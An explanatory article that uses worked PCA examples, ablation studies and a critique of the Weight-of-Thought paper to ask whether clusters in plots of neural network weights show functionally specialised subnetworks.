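# Do clusters in plots of neural network weights show functionally specialised subnetworks?

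## What a plot of weights shows, and what the claim about subnetworks adds

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by repeated multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, come from training on examples, and a large network has billions of them. To look for order among the weights, researchers can treat those of each small part of the network as the coordinates of a point, reduce the points to two or three dimensions, and plot them. The points sometimes form clusters, from which some researchers have concluded that the network contains parts with separate jobs. For example, Punjwani and Heck (2025), in *Weight-of-Thought Reasoning*, drew such a plot for a small reasoning model and took its clusters as support for functionally specialised subnetworks.

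A subnetwork is a subset of a network's units or weights, treated as a part that computes something. A network can have specialised subnetworks that no plot of its weights reveals, so whether it has them is a separate question from whether such a plot is evidence for them.

### Units, weights and dots

A neural network is made of units, or neurons. Each unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Activations change with the input, but weights stay fixed once training ends, so a plot of weights can be made without running the network on any input or task.

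Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a layer of four units called A, B, C and D, and two outputs. Unit A multiplies x₁ by 3 and x₂ by 2, so the pair (3, 2) describes everything it does with its inputs. This pair is its weight vector, the list of learned numbers on the connections into (or out of) one unit, treated as a point in space. Each vector here has only two numbers, so we can plot all four units on a sheet of paper. A unit in a large language model can have thousands of incoming weights, which is too many dimensions to draw.

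In some plots the dots are node embeddings instead. A node embedding is a learned vector that stands for one node of a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) joined by links (edges). Many neural networks that work on graphs use message passing, which means they repeatedly recompute each node's vector from its old value and its neighbours' vectors. Punjwani and Heck's model has "reasoning nodes" of this kind. It computes each node's starting vector from the input and the node's own weights, then updates it over several rounds. Because the resulting vectors change with the input while the weights stay fixed, a plot of the vectors can't replace a plot of the weights.

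### Principal component analysis by hand

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. *Principal Component Analysis* (Pankavich and Swanson, 2016) describes it in five steps, which the four units above can illustrate.

1. Collect the points and average them. The weight vectors are A (3, 2), B (2, 3), C (−1, 0) and D (0, −1), and their mean is (1, 1).
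2. Centre the points by subtracting the mean from each. This gives (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2).
3. Form the covariance matrix, a square table of how much each coordinate varies and how far the coordinates rise and fall together. The squares of the first coordinate add up to 10, as do those of the second, and the products of the two add up to 8. Dividing by the number of points minus one, which is 3, gives a matrix with 10/3 in both diagonal places and 8/3 in the other two.
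4. Find the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that it stretches without turning. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (6, 6), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with a stretch factor, or eigenvalue, of 6. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2/3, −2/3), so the other eigenvalue is 2/3.
5. Project the centred points onto the eigenvectors, scaled to length one. Unit A's coordinate on the leading direction is (2 + 1)/√2, or about 2.12.

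| Unit | Weight vector | Centred | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| B | (2, 3) | (1, 2) | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| C | (−1, 0) | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | −0.71 |
| D | (0, −1) | (−1, −2) | −2.12 | 0.71 |

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) show in *Principal component analysis* why eigenvectors are the right directions. If S is the covariance matrix and a is a direction of length one, the variance of the points along a is aᵀSa. Maximising this variance while holding the length of a at one gives Sa = λa, so a is an eigenvector of S, and the variance along it is λ.

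The share of variance explained by a component is therefore its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. In the example, the first component explains 6/(6 + 2/3), or 90%. On a plot of that component alone, A and B land on one point, and C and D land on another. A and B are about 1.4 apart in the original plane, but that difference lies in the 10% of the variance that the plot leaves out.

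A high share of the variance means that the plot loses little of the spread, not that the points form groups. Pankavich and Swanson also analyse the heights and weights of 30 young adults and find eigenvalues of 191.46 and 0.76, so one component holds over 99% of the variance. This is simply because taller people tend to weigh more and weight in pounds varies far more than height in inches.

Jolliffe and Cadima describe the main uses of PCA as descriptive rather than inferential. In one example, they plot 88 fossil teeth, each with nine measurements, on two components that carry over 95% of the variance, and see a compact group and a broader one. They tentatively match the compact group to a species of the early mammal *Kuehneotherium*. PCA gave the positions of the teeth in the plot, but identifying the species required other information.

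### Three claims in one picture

A plot offered as evidence of specialised subnetworks has to support three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- The clustering claim: the points form groups whose members lie closer to one another than to the rest.
- The connection claim: each group is a connected part of the network.
- The function claim: each group serves one kind of task, such as logic or arithmetic.

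A plot of weights is direct evidence only about whether the weights cluster. Judging even that requires a comparison with a null model, which lacks the claimed structure but is otherwise the same, because random points can also look clumped.

The connection claim is about structural modularity, the division of a network into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines modularity as the property that lets a network be divided into subnetworks based on its connectivity. To measure it, researchers treat the network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as edges. The usual score, Q, is the share of connections that fall inside the groups minus the share expected if the same connections were placed at random. Closeness in a weight plot does not measure connection. Units A and B are close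 because they weight the inputs in similar proportions, but no connection runs between them, as is normal for two units in the same layer.

The function claim is about functional specialisation. A part of a network is functionally specialised if one kind of task depends on it much more than other kinds do. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) describes an ideal case in which every sub-task is necessary for good overall performance, and each sub-task is carried out by a single group of units that does nothing else. Real networks are specialised to the degree that they approach this ideal.

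Researchers usually test for functional specialisation by ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of a network to see how its behaviour changes. They might set the activations of a group of units to zero, or replace them with their average values. Damage alone is weak evidence of specialisation, because removing any large set of units can cause it. Hod and colleagues therefore compare each group with random groups of the same size from the same layer. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026) uses a stricter control that also matches the magnitude of the weights. Removing a selected set of parameters ended a model's ability to write code, but removing the same number of parameters with similar magnitudes did not.

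If removing one part of a network harms one task and spares another, the harmed task may just be more fragile and would have suffered from almost any damage. Researchers can address this by looking for a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms task 1 and spares task 2, while removing part B does the reverse. Neuroscientists treat this pattern as the strongest evidence for separate functions, but Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, warn that single lesions can mislead even when their results form a double dissociation. For example, two parts that back each other up may both look unnecessary when a researcher removes them one at a time.

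### Clusters without specialisation, and the reverse

The four-unit network, with weights added to its outputs, shows how one claim can be true without the other. The first output is A + 2C and the second is B + 2D. If we leave out the nonlinear step to keep the arithmetic short, the first output equals x₁ + 2x₂ (task 1) and the second equals 2x₁ + x₂ (task 2). With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the correct answers are 5 and 4.

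| Units removed | Task 1 (correct: 5) | Task 2 (correct: 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 |
| A and B, one cluster in the plot | −2 | −4 |
| C and D, the other cluster | 7 | 8 |
| A and C | 0 | 4 |
| B and D | 5 | 0 |

The weights do form two clusters, but neither cluster serves a single task, since removing either one ruins the answers to both tasks. The network does have specialised parts, with a perfect double dissociation between them, but each part contains one unit from each cluster. The plot doesn't show these parts because it uses only incoming weights, and a unit's contribution to a task also depends on its outgoing weights.

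Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped the units of simple trained networks by how they respond to inputs and, separately, by how they affect the output. Different measures of response mostly gave similar groups, as did different measures of effect on the output, but there was little agreement between the two kinds of grouping.

Subnetworks can be specialised even when their weights form no clusters. For example, four units could have the incoming weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). These points sit at the corners of a square, each principal component explains 50% of the variance, and no grouping stands out. If the first two units feed only one output and the last two feed only the other, each pair still serves its own task.

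Plotting outgoing weights would solve the problem in that example, but it would not help where specialisation does not follow the boundaries between units. Suppose that task 1 needs a quantity s and task 2 a quantity t, and that two units have the activations s + t and s − t. Switching off either unit damages both tasks. But the average of the two activations is s, so subtracting that average from both units removes s and leaves t intact. The specialised part here is a subspace, a set of directions in a layer's activity, which may involve many units.

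Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this arrangement in small recurrent networks (networks that feed their activity back into themselves) trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They compared a task of responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with a task of judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks whose units use tanh, a smooth function that levels off at both ends, most units took part in both tasks. Removing the units more associated with one task gave a score of 0.00 on an index of double dissociation, and searching for a better assignment of units to tasks raised it only to 0.08. Removing subspaces instead gave 0.37 when the method could only rotate the axes and 0.47 when it could also skew them. A search for separable directions may find some by chance, but the removal tests used data held out from the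 search. The study measured activity and did not plot weights, but it is relevant to weight plots because each dot in a plot of weight vectors represents a whole unit.

The connection claim can also hold while the function claim fails. Béna and Goodman built networks from two densely wired modules, gave each module its own handwritten digit to recognise, and varied the number of connections between them. With two equal modules, Q cannot exceed 0.5. Even when Q was above 0.4, with fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections remaining, the modules specialised only weakly. Strong specialisation appeared only when Q was close to its maximum. These results from toy networks with 25 units per module show that modular structure does not guarantee specialised function, but not how often large models have one without the other.

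Weights can still be informative. Hod and colleagues used the weights alone to divide image classifiers into groups of neurons, then removed the groups and measured the damage to performance. These groups were important more often than random groups, though not always more important on average.

### Inspecting, editing and trusting a model by its parts

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says people want to understand a network's mechanisms so that they can monitor a model for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit its parameters, and predict how it will act in new situations. The paper reports that networks do not divide naturally into individual neurons or layers. It describes the work as splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and checking the proposal. A labelled cluster plot provides a way to split the network and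 a proposal for what each part does, but it does not check that proposal.

Monitoring only a cluster labelled "logic" will miss any logical reasoning that happens elsewhere, and deleting the cluster may damage something unrelated. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) shows how far this depends on the ability. In three language models, a simple classifier could identify a question's broad academic subject from the activations with over 85% accuracy. Yet none of the 939,008 neurons had as much as 60% of its total activity across four subject areas in a single area. Removing the neurons most selective for a subject did at most 2.4 times as much damage to that subject as to the others, so the neurons are somewhat selective, but removing them is a poor way to target one subject.

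The results differed for languages and computer code, where between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed the same threshold. Removing a language's neurons harmed performance on that language at least 37 times as much as on the rest. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) also found largely separate neurons for language and for formal, physical and social reasoning. However, even a well-separated group of neurons can matter for other tasks. When Armstrong and colleagues removed the code neurons, accuracy on mathematical word problems fell by 16 to 24 percentage points more than when they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

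Finding the right part of a network does not settle how to change it, either. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, can remove a chosen ability. But it also cites a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that editing the weights where researchers have located something is not always the most effective way to change what a model does.

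## How published work has read roles from such plots

Researchers have used PCA to look for roles inside neural networks since at least 1994, when Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane applied it to contributions. A unit's contribution is the activation it sends along a connection multiplied by the connection's weight. In the four-unit network, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, unit A has an activation of 7 and a weight of 1 to the first output, so it contributes 7. Unit C has an activation of −1 and a weight of 2, so it contributes −2, and together they give the correct answer of 5. Contributions therefore reflect both outgoing weights and activity on real inputs, whereas Punjwani and Heck plotted weights alone.

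### The Weight-of-Thought model

The model answers five kinds of short problems. It chooses between answers such as yes and no for syllogisms and geometry questions, and produces a number for number sequences, algebra word problems and combinatorics. It works in five steps.

1. GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, turns the text of the problem into a vector.
2. A component called the weight analyser computes "pathway information" from the network's own weights. Punjwani and Heck write this step as P = Ψ(W) but do not specify the function Ψ.
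3. Eight reasoning nodes, each a small two-layer network, compute their starting vectors from the input. The pathway information adjusts each node's result.
4. The nodes exchange messages over several rounds. The strength of a message depends on the current vectors of both nodes and on the pathway information.
5. The model combines the eight vectors into one, refines it in four further steps and passes it to an output for that type of problem.

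The researchers trained the model for 20 epochs (passes through the training examples). They report 0.91 accuracy on syllogisms, compared with 0.88 for a language model with about 175 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning. This accuracy measures how well the design works, but a model can score well whether or not its parts specialise.

### Its three figures

The first figure in Punjwani and Heck's paper plots each weight vector as a dot along three principal components. Purple dots stand for logical reasoning, blue for mathematical reasoning and orange for contextual. Punjwani and Heck write that the groupings "corroborate the presence of functionally specialized subnetworks".

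The second figure uses heatmaps to show how similar the nodes' embeddings are to one another after epochs 1, 6, 11, 16 and 20. The similarities are fairly uniform at first, and the nodes resemble one another less by the end. The researchers conclude that the nodes have taken on distinct roles in logical, numerical and contextual work. However, embeddings can become less similar during training without the nodes taking on distinct roles, and a low similarity between two nodes does not show what either one does.

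The third figure is a matrix of connection strengths between nodes with names such as Input, Parse, Logic, Math, Verify and Output. Dashed boxes mark a strong path from Input to Output through the other nodes. Punjwani and Heck take this as confirmation that training strengthens the pathways that matter for solving problems. They do not explain how they matched the names to the eight nodes or which problems the matrix describes. In their equations, the strength of a message depends on the nodes' current vectors, so it can change from one problem to the next.

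They also write that different nodes become more active for different aspects of a task, and refer to the first two figures, but neither figure shows activity on separate tasks. Their worked examples include remarks such as "High activation in logical nodes" but don't give the activation values.

For the scatter plot, a reader would need several details to judge the clusters:

| Detail | In the preprint | Why it matters |
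|---|---|---|
| Choice of vectors | "Selected" vectors, with no selection rule | Leaving out intermediate vectors can create gaps between groups |
| Place in the network | No information | Vectors from different layers can separate for reasons unrelated to tasks |
| Number of dots | No information | A few random dots can easily look clumped |
| Colours | Three kinds of reasoning, with no method of assigning them | If the colours came from the positions, the two will match automatically |
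| Variance explained | Three components, with no percentages | The plot may leave out most of the differences between vectors |
| Comparison case | No random or untrained network | Similar groups might appear without any learning |
| Repeated runs | None | The groups might appear in only one trained model |

A version with the same title and abstract appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of REALM, a workshop on language-model agents.

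The orange dots are labelled "contextual reasoning", but none of the five kinds of problem tests it, so the accuracy and error scores can't be used to check what those dots do. The clusters may still be real, and the model may still have specialised parts, but the plot is weak evidence for either.

### What the ablation removed

Punjwani and Heck also report an ablation study comparing the full model with five variants that each lack or simplify one component, including one without "node specialization". They report accuracy averaged over the yes-or-no tasks and error averaged over the numerical ones.

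| Version | Relative score | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.00 | 0.880 | 1.20 |
| No message passing | 0.85 | 0.748 | 1.41 |
| No weight direction | 0.77 | 0.678 | 1.56 |
| One refinement step | 0.90 | 0.792 | 1.33 |
| No node specialization | 0.88 | 0.774 | 1.36 |
| Linear chain only | 0.72 | 0.634 | 1.67 |

The ablation that lowered accuracy from 0.880 to 0.774 tested a component of the design, not the clusters, which are groups of weights in one trained model. To test the purple cluster, a researcher would remove the weights behind the purple dots, leave the rest of the trained model unchanged, and check whether accuracy falls more on syllogisms than on number sequences. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights would give a comparison.

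A design component can help for reasons unrelated to logic or mathematics. For instance, if the variant made all eight nodes share one set of weights, it would have fewer parameters to fit the training examples. Punjwani and Heck do not describe the variant's nodes. They also give no results for individual tasks, so the table cannot show that losing a component harmed one kind of reasoning but not another.

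Each row of the table seems to contain one estimated number rather than two independent results. In every row, the accuracy is 0.880 multiplied by the relative score, and the error is 1.20 divided by it, up to rounding. For the variant without node specialization, the accuracy is 0.880 × 0.88 = 0.774 and the error is 1.20/0.88 = 1.36. Separate measurements on different tasks would rarely agree so exactly, and the researchers describe the relative scores as "estimated". The table also gives the full model's average error as 1.20, but the three errors in the paper's main results (0.81, 0.94 and 1.02) average 0.92.

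A more direct approach is to label weights by what they do. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) describes a network that learned five rules. The researchers scored each weight by its effect on the output under each rule, and labelled it with the rules for which it mattered. They then measured the network's accuracy using only the weights labelled for a given rule or combination of rules. Weights in earlier layers tended to support several rules, while deeper layers had more weights that served only one. These labels come from measured effects, so they do not depend on where the weights would fall in a plot.

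### Nodes that differ by design

Even a clear separation between the eight nodes might come from how the model works, because the pathway information treats each node differently. The starting vector of node i is

nᵢ = σ(Wᵢx₀ ⊙ Pᵢ).

Here x₀ is the vector for the problem, Wᵢ is the node's own weights, Pᵢ is its share of the pathway information and σ is a nonlinear function. The symbol ⊙ stands for the adjustment, which usually means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry.

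Suppose two nodes have identical weights and both compute (4, 4) from the same problem, but the first node's pathway information is (1, 0) and the second's is (0, 1). If we leave out σ, their starting vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 4), which are at right angles and so have a cosine similarity of zero. The nodes look completely different even though they have learned to do the same thing.

The weights can separate in the same way. Where a node's pathway information is zero, the matching row of its weights has no effect on the output, so changing that row would not reduce the training error. Training would therefore change different rows for two nodes with zeros in different places.

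Punjwani and Heck write that node specialization "arises from the pathway-guided initialization". By "initialization" they mean the calculation above, which the model repeats for each problem. The similarities were uniform after the first epoch, which suggests that the pathway information did not strongly separate the nodes from the start. But that information depends on weights that change during training, so it could still separate them later. Training the same model with identical pathway information for every node would show how much of the separation arises without differences in that information.

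### Circles and spirals in embeddings

Some researchers have used a PCA plot to guess how a network works and tested the guess by running the network. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) begins with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock numbered 0 to 4, for example, 4 + 4 is 3. A network trained on this task learns an embedding for each number, so each dot in the plot represents a possible input rather than a part of the network. In an earlier plot by Liu and colleagues, the numbers form a circle on the first two principal components.

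The circle alone does not show how the network adds. To find out, researchers take a grid of points across the plot, convert each point back into a full-length vector, feed it to the rest of the network and record the answer. The answers divide the plot into pie-shaped slices. Kitouni and colleagues conclude that the network averages the embeddings of the two numbers and returns the answer for the slice where the average falls.

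A clock with five numbers shows why this method works. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 sit at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. The midpoint between 1 and 2 lies in the direction of 108°. The midpoint between 0 and 3 lies in the direction of 288°, as does the midpoint of 4 with itself. All three pairs add up to 3 on this clock, and no pair with a different sum has its midpoint in either direction. The network can therefore give the right answer by labelling both directions "3". This explanation predicts the answer for every pair of numbers, so a researcher can check it against the network's answers.

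The circle may still be only part of the mechanism. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examined transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the same task. These networks formed a compact circular structure when they moved from memorising examples to solving new ones. As training continued under regularisation, which discourages needlessly complex solutions, the structure spread into many copies that did the same job. A plot of two components could then show just one copy, and removing it might have little effect on the network's performance.

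Order in an embedding plot can also come from regularities in the training data. In *Probability Signature*, Yao and Xu (2025) trained small networks to add two numbers from 11 to 20 to a third number, and varied which statistics of the data distinguished the numbers in that range from each other. In one version, these numbers tended to appear with different answers. In another, they appeared with the same answers but alongside different numbers in the input. Both versions produced embeddings in numerical order, though the order took longer to form in the second. Yao and Xu also show mathematically that, in a purely linear network, these statistics help determine how each embedding changes during training. A network would therefore often produce an ordered plot when neighbouring numbers appear in similar examples. Testing whether the network uses the order requires something like the grid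 of points above.

Kitouni and colleagues mainly studied networks they trained to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the number of protons and neutrons. These properties include the binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. In their plots, each dot is the embedding of one proton number or one neutron number, and the dots form a spiral when plotted on three principal components. The researchers note that PCA can produce wave-like patterns from data that contain none, so they used several checks.

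- They kept only the leading components of the embeddings or activations, set the others to zero and ran the rest of the network. A relatively small number of components recovered most of the performance.
- They fitted a spiral to the dots and changed its shape. Lengthening it shifted the predicted energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the curves in the predictions. These effects resemble two terms in a standard formula for binding energy.
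- They trained networks on different properties. The spiral appeared only when the network had to predict binding energy.
- They trained networks on nine different shares of the data, with three random starts for each. Embeddings in a more consistent numerical order went with smaller errors on new nuclei, but order had no relation to errors on the training data.

Besides the ordered spiral, the same plots show something closer to clusters, because even and odd proton numbers separate along one component. To measure the separation, Kitouni and colleagues divided the average distance between even and odd numbers by the average distance within the two groups. The ratio is about 1 if evenness makes no difference, and it was higher in networks that predicted new nuclei well. The labels cannot have come from the plot, since a number is even or odd regardless of its position. The separation also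 makes physical sense, because protons and neutrons tend to form pairs.

Some of the evidence is weaker. The researchers fitted their spiral to the part of the plot that looked most like one. They also matched patterns in a later layer to terms from nuclear theory by similarity, and with so many patterns and terms, some will resemble each other by chance. But the tests on the spiral show that the network's predictions depend on its shape. These tests support a claim about how the network represents its inputs, but they do not divide the network into subnetworks.

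### Clustering the effects of damage

When a claim is about functional roles, it is more natural to cluster the effects of removing parts than the weights. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) did this in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, using a network that steers a robot to guide a metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. They trained the network from scratch five times and each time divided the neurons of its second-to-last layer into ten groups. They then switched off one group at a time and recorded the robot's sideways and turning movements for each of 24 images. This gave 50 points, one per removal, each with 48 coordinates.

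The researchers grouped the dots with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres, assigns each dot to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its dots and repeats the last two steps. They clustered the dots before using PCA to draw the picture, so the projection cannot have created the clusters. They tried between 2 and 12 clusters and chose six, which had the best silhouette score, 0.309. This score runs from −1 to 1 and compares each dot's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. A score of 0.309 means that dots were typically about 30% closer to their own cluster than to the next, so the groups are fairly loose.

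Lillian and colleagues conclude that the neurons have six loosely defined roles, and that the same roles appear each time they train the network. As evidence, they report that every cluster contains removals from at least four of the five training runs. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the average cluster has about eight of the 50 removals, and eight drawn at random would come from at least four runs about 90% of the time. The mixture does show that the clusters don't simply correspond to the five runs.

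The roles are also broad. Removing a group of neurons shifted the robot's movement in one direction regardless of the image, and only a few groups had a large effect. A cluster might therefore contain neurons that push the robot left on every kind of wire, rather than neurons that handle left-hand bends. The robot could still perform every movement after any single group was removed. The researchers call for larger datasets and groups of different sizes, since their division into ten groups may have been arbitrary.

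### Clustering text by a model's response

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, clustered pieces of text by how the parts of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, respond to them. Each of their 780,000 dots represents a token (a word or part of a word) together with the text before it, and has one coordinate for each of the model's attention heads.

The coordinate is called a susceptibility. To estimate it, the researchers sample many sets of weights close to the trained ones and calculate

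χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

Here φ is a quantity measured at one attention head, ℓ is the model's error on the token, L is its average error on all text, and Cov is covariance. Two tokens are close if the model's errors on them vary similarly with the behaviour of the attention heads.

Gordon and colleagues looked for clusters by linking each dot to its nearest neighbours and searching for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that lead outside it. They found 510 clusters. They also drew the dots with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together in two or three dimensions, but only as an illustration.

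The clusters reflect how a token is used as well as which token it is. The asterisk falls into different clusters depending on whether it means multiplication or marks italic text, while different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign fall into the same cluster. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the labels, and the researchers reviewed them. In most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the cluster's examples.

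Two further checks used other models. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into a small number of recognisable features, had already produced features for a larger Pythia model, and 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) matched one of them. The researchers also recalculated conductance from the responses of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The original clusters stayed well below the conductance of random groups of dots, which was about 1. This is better evidence than the clusters' low conductance in Pythia-14M, because the search had selected them for low conductance in that model.

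These results support the view that the model responds differently to hundreds of patterns in text. But each cluster is a group of tokens, and a token's position depends on every attention head, so the clusters do not show that the model has hundreds of subnetworks. A cluster of multiplication signs could reflect a few dedicated heads or a slight response spread across all of them. Gordon and colleagues leave it to future work to use susceptibilities to change a model's internal structure.

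## Choosing what each dot stands for

Before drawing a plot, a researcher has to decide what each dot stands for and which dots to include. These decisions limit what a cluster can mean and can create clusters unrelated to tasks.

### Five kinds of dot

A layer's weights form a matrix, or table, in which each row holds one unit's incoming weights and each column holds the outgoing weights of one unit in the previous layer. The same matrix can therefore give two different plots, one with a dot for each row and one with a dot for each column.

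| Each dot is | Its coordinates | What a cluster would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A single weight | One number | Some connections have similar strengths |
| A unit's incoming weights | One number per input | Some units respond to similar combinations of inputs |
| A unit's outgoing weights | One number per unit in the next layer | Some units affect the next layer in similar ways |
| A whole matrix | Every weight in the matrix | Some layers or networks have similar weights in the same positions |
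| A node embedding | The node's vector | Some nodes have similar vectors, often because they have similar neighbours |

None of these meanings involves a task. Outgoing weights come closest to indicating one when the units feed the outputs directly. In the four-unit network, the outgoing weights are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, (2, 0) for C and (0, 2) for D. A is 1 away from C and about 1.4 away from B, so this plot pairs the units by task, unlike the plot of incoming weights. But most units in a deep network feed other hidden units, so their outgoing weights do not indicate a task either.

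### Which layers and units to include

All the units in one layer have the same inputs, so the first coordinate means the same thing for all their dots. Units in different layers of an ordinary network have different inputs, so their first coordinates are weights from unrelated units, and a short distance between their dots has no clear meaning. Transformers are a partial exception, because every layer reads from and adds to one shared vector.

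Layers also differ in their number of inputs. He initialisation, a common way to set the starting weights, draws each weight at random with a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs. This is 0.14 for a layer with 100 inputs and 0.014 for a layer with 10,000, so a plot of single weights from both layers would show a wide group and a narrow one before any training. The neurons' vectors of incoming weights would have the same typical length in both layers, √2, but they would have 100 entries in one layer and 10,000 in the other. To plot them together, the researcher would have to drop entries from the larger vectors or pad the smaller ones with zeros. Either choice adds a difference between the layers that did not come from training.

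The simplest control is to draw a separate plot for each layer and type of matrix. If the original plot mixes them, the researcher can recolour its dots by layer, matrix type, vector length and number of inputs. If one of these colourings matches the clusters as well as the task labels do, the plot can't show whether the clusters reflect that property or the task. The separate plots are still necessary because different layers may do different jobs, so such a match doesn't rule out specialisation.

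Leaving out units can create clusters too. Suppose the positions of 1,000 units along one axis follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a researcher plots only the "strongest" units, those more than two standard deviations from zero. About 46 dots remain, in two groups separated by a wide gap that isn't there when all the units are plotted. Punjwani and Heck don't give a selection rule, so a reader can't check their plot for this problem. Plotting every unit in the layer avoids it.

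### Dead units, starting weights and built-in roles

A unit is dead if its activation stays at or near zero on every input. A ReLU unit replaces negative totals with zero, so when it is dead, small changes to its incoming weights do not affect the output and it stops learning. Those weights then stay where they were, or shrink towards zero if the training method penalises large weights. Dead units can therefore form a cluster separate from the other units even though they have no function.

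Dead units can be common in one layer of a model and rare in another. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, examined the first, middle and last layers of several language models. In OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU, 23% of the examined units in the first layer were dead, compared with 0.2% in the middle layer and 0.1% in the last. Phi-2, which uses a smoother function called GELU, had 21.5% in the first layer and almost none in the others. Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen models had at most 0.05% in any of the three layers. The training method also affects how many units are inactive. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that training with the recommended strength of a penalty that encourages inactivity left over 30% of feedforward units inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens.

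Pruning, which shrinks a network by setting its weakest weights to zero, has a similar effect. Some units lose all their connections, and a plot would place them all at the origin. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) left such units out of their analysis in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. A researcher can look for dead units by running the network on varied inputs and marking the units that never respond, then draw the plot with and without them.

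Differences in the starting weights can also survive training. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden unit one of ten tags at random. They multiplied the starting weights between units with the same tag by 4.6 and between units with different tags by 0.6, then trained the networks as usual to recognise handwritten digits. They measured the result with n-cut, a score that is lower when strong connections lie within groups.

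| Starting weights | n-cut after training | n-cut after pruning | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 8.88 | 98.4% |
| Strengthened within random tags | 8.72 | 5.75 | 98.3% |

The tags were unrelated to the digits, but they made the trained networks' connections more clustered and barely changed accuracy. The effect was much weaker in convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. N-cut measures connections rather than distances in a plot, but a plot of weights could also show traces of the starting values.

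The control is to plot the same vectors before training. Any clusters that already appear there did not come from learning. The untrained network must have the same design as the trained one, because the design affects the score. Filan and colleagues found n-cuts of 8.45 to 8.63 in untrained VGG networks, which are convolutional image classifiers. These look more clustered than the ordinary trained networks in the table did before pruning.

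Some designs also give parts of a network separate roles. Inception-V3, an image classifier built from parallel branches, had an n-cut of 2.91, compared with 7.80 for VGG-16. When Filan and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths within each layer of Inception-V3, the n-cut rose only to 2.94, so most of its clustering comes from the branches.

Punjwani and Heck's model has separate outputs for yes-or-no and numerical problems. If the selected vectors include weights from these outputs, a "logical" group and a "mathematical" group could appear because the researchers built one output for each. The model also begins with GPT-2, so clusters could instead separate GPT-2's weights, which would normally have been trained extensively already, from the weights of the new parts, which would have started from random values. Plotting only one matrix that every task uses would rule out both explanations.

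### Rescaling half the units

The length of a weight vector can change without changing what the network computes. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias (a constant added to its weighted sum) by 10, its activation becomes 10 times as large. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this exactly. The same is true for any other positive number.

Suppose a network has two inputs, four ReLU units (E, F, G and H) with no biases, and one output. We rescale units E and H by 10 and leave F and G unchanged. The contributions below are for the input (1, 2).

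| Unit | Incoming before | Outgoing before | Incoming after | Outgoing after | Contribution before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (4, 5) | 1 | (40, 50) | 0.1 | 14 |
| F | (5, 4) | 1 | (5, 4) | 1 | 13 |
| G | (4, 4) | 1 | (4, 4) | 1 | 12 |
| H | (5, 5) | 1 | (50, 50) | 0.1 | 15 |

Both networks output 54, and they agree on every other input too. But their plots of incoming weights look very different. Before rescaling, the dots are at the corners of a small square, and each principal component explains 50% of the variance. After rescaling, F and G are 1 apart and E and H are 10 apart, while the two pairs are almost 58 apart. The first component now explains 99% of the variance, and the plot has two clear clusters.

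Filan and colleagues faced this problem when they trained networks with a reward for clustering. Training could improve the score by rescaling units, which would not make a network "any more modular in any real sense". So after each training step, they set the length of every hidden unit's incoming vector, including its bias, to √2 and adjusted the outgoing weights to compensate. If we do this in the example, E becomes (0.88, 1.10), F becomes (1.10, 0.88), and G and H both become (1, 1), whether or not we rescaled them first. The two clusters disappear, and G and H turn out to respond to the same combination of inputs.

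Normalising also hides how strongly a unit affects the output. To show that strength, a researcher can size each dot by the product of the lengths of the unit's incoming and outgoing vectors. This product is 6.4 for unit E before and after rescaling.

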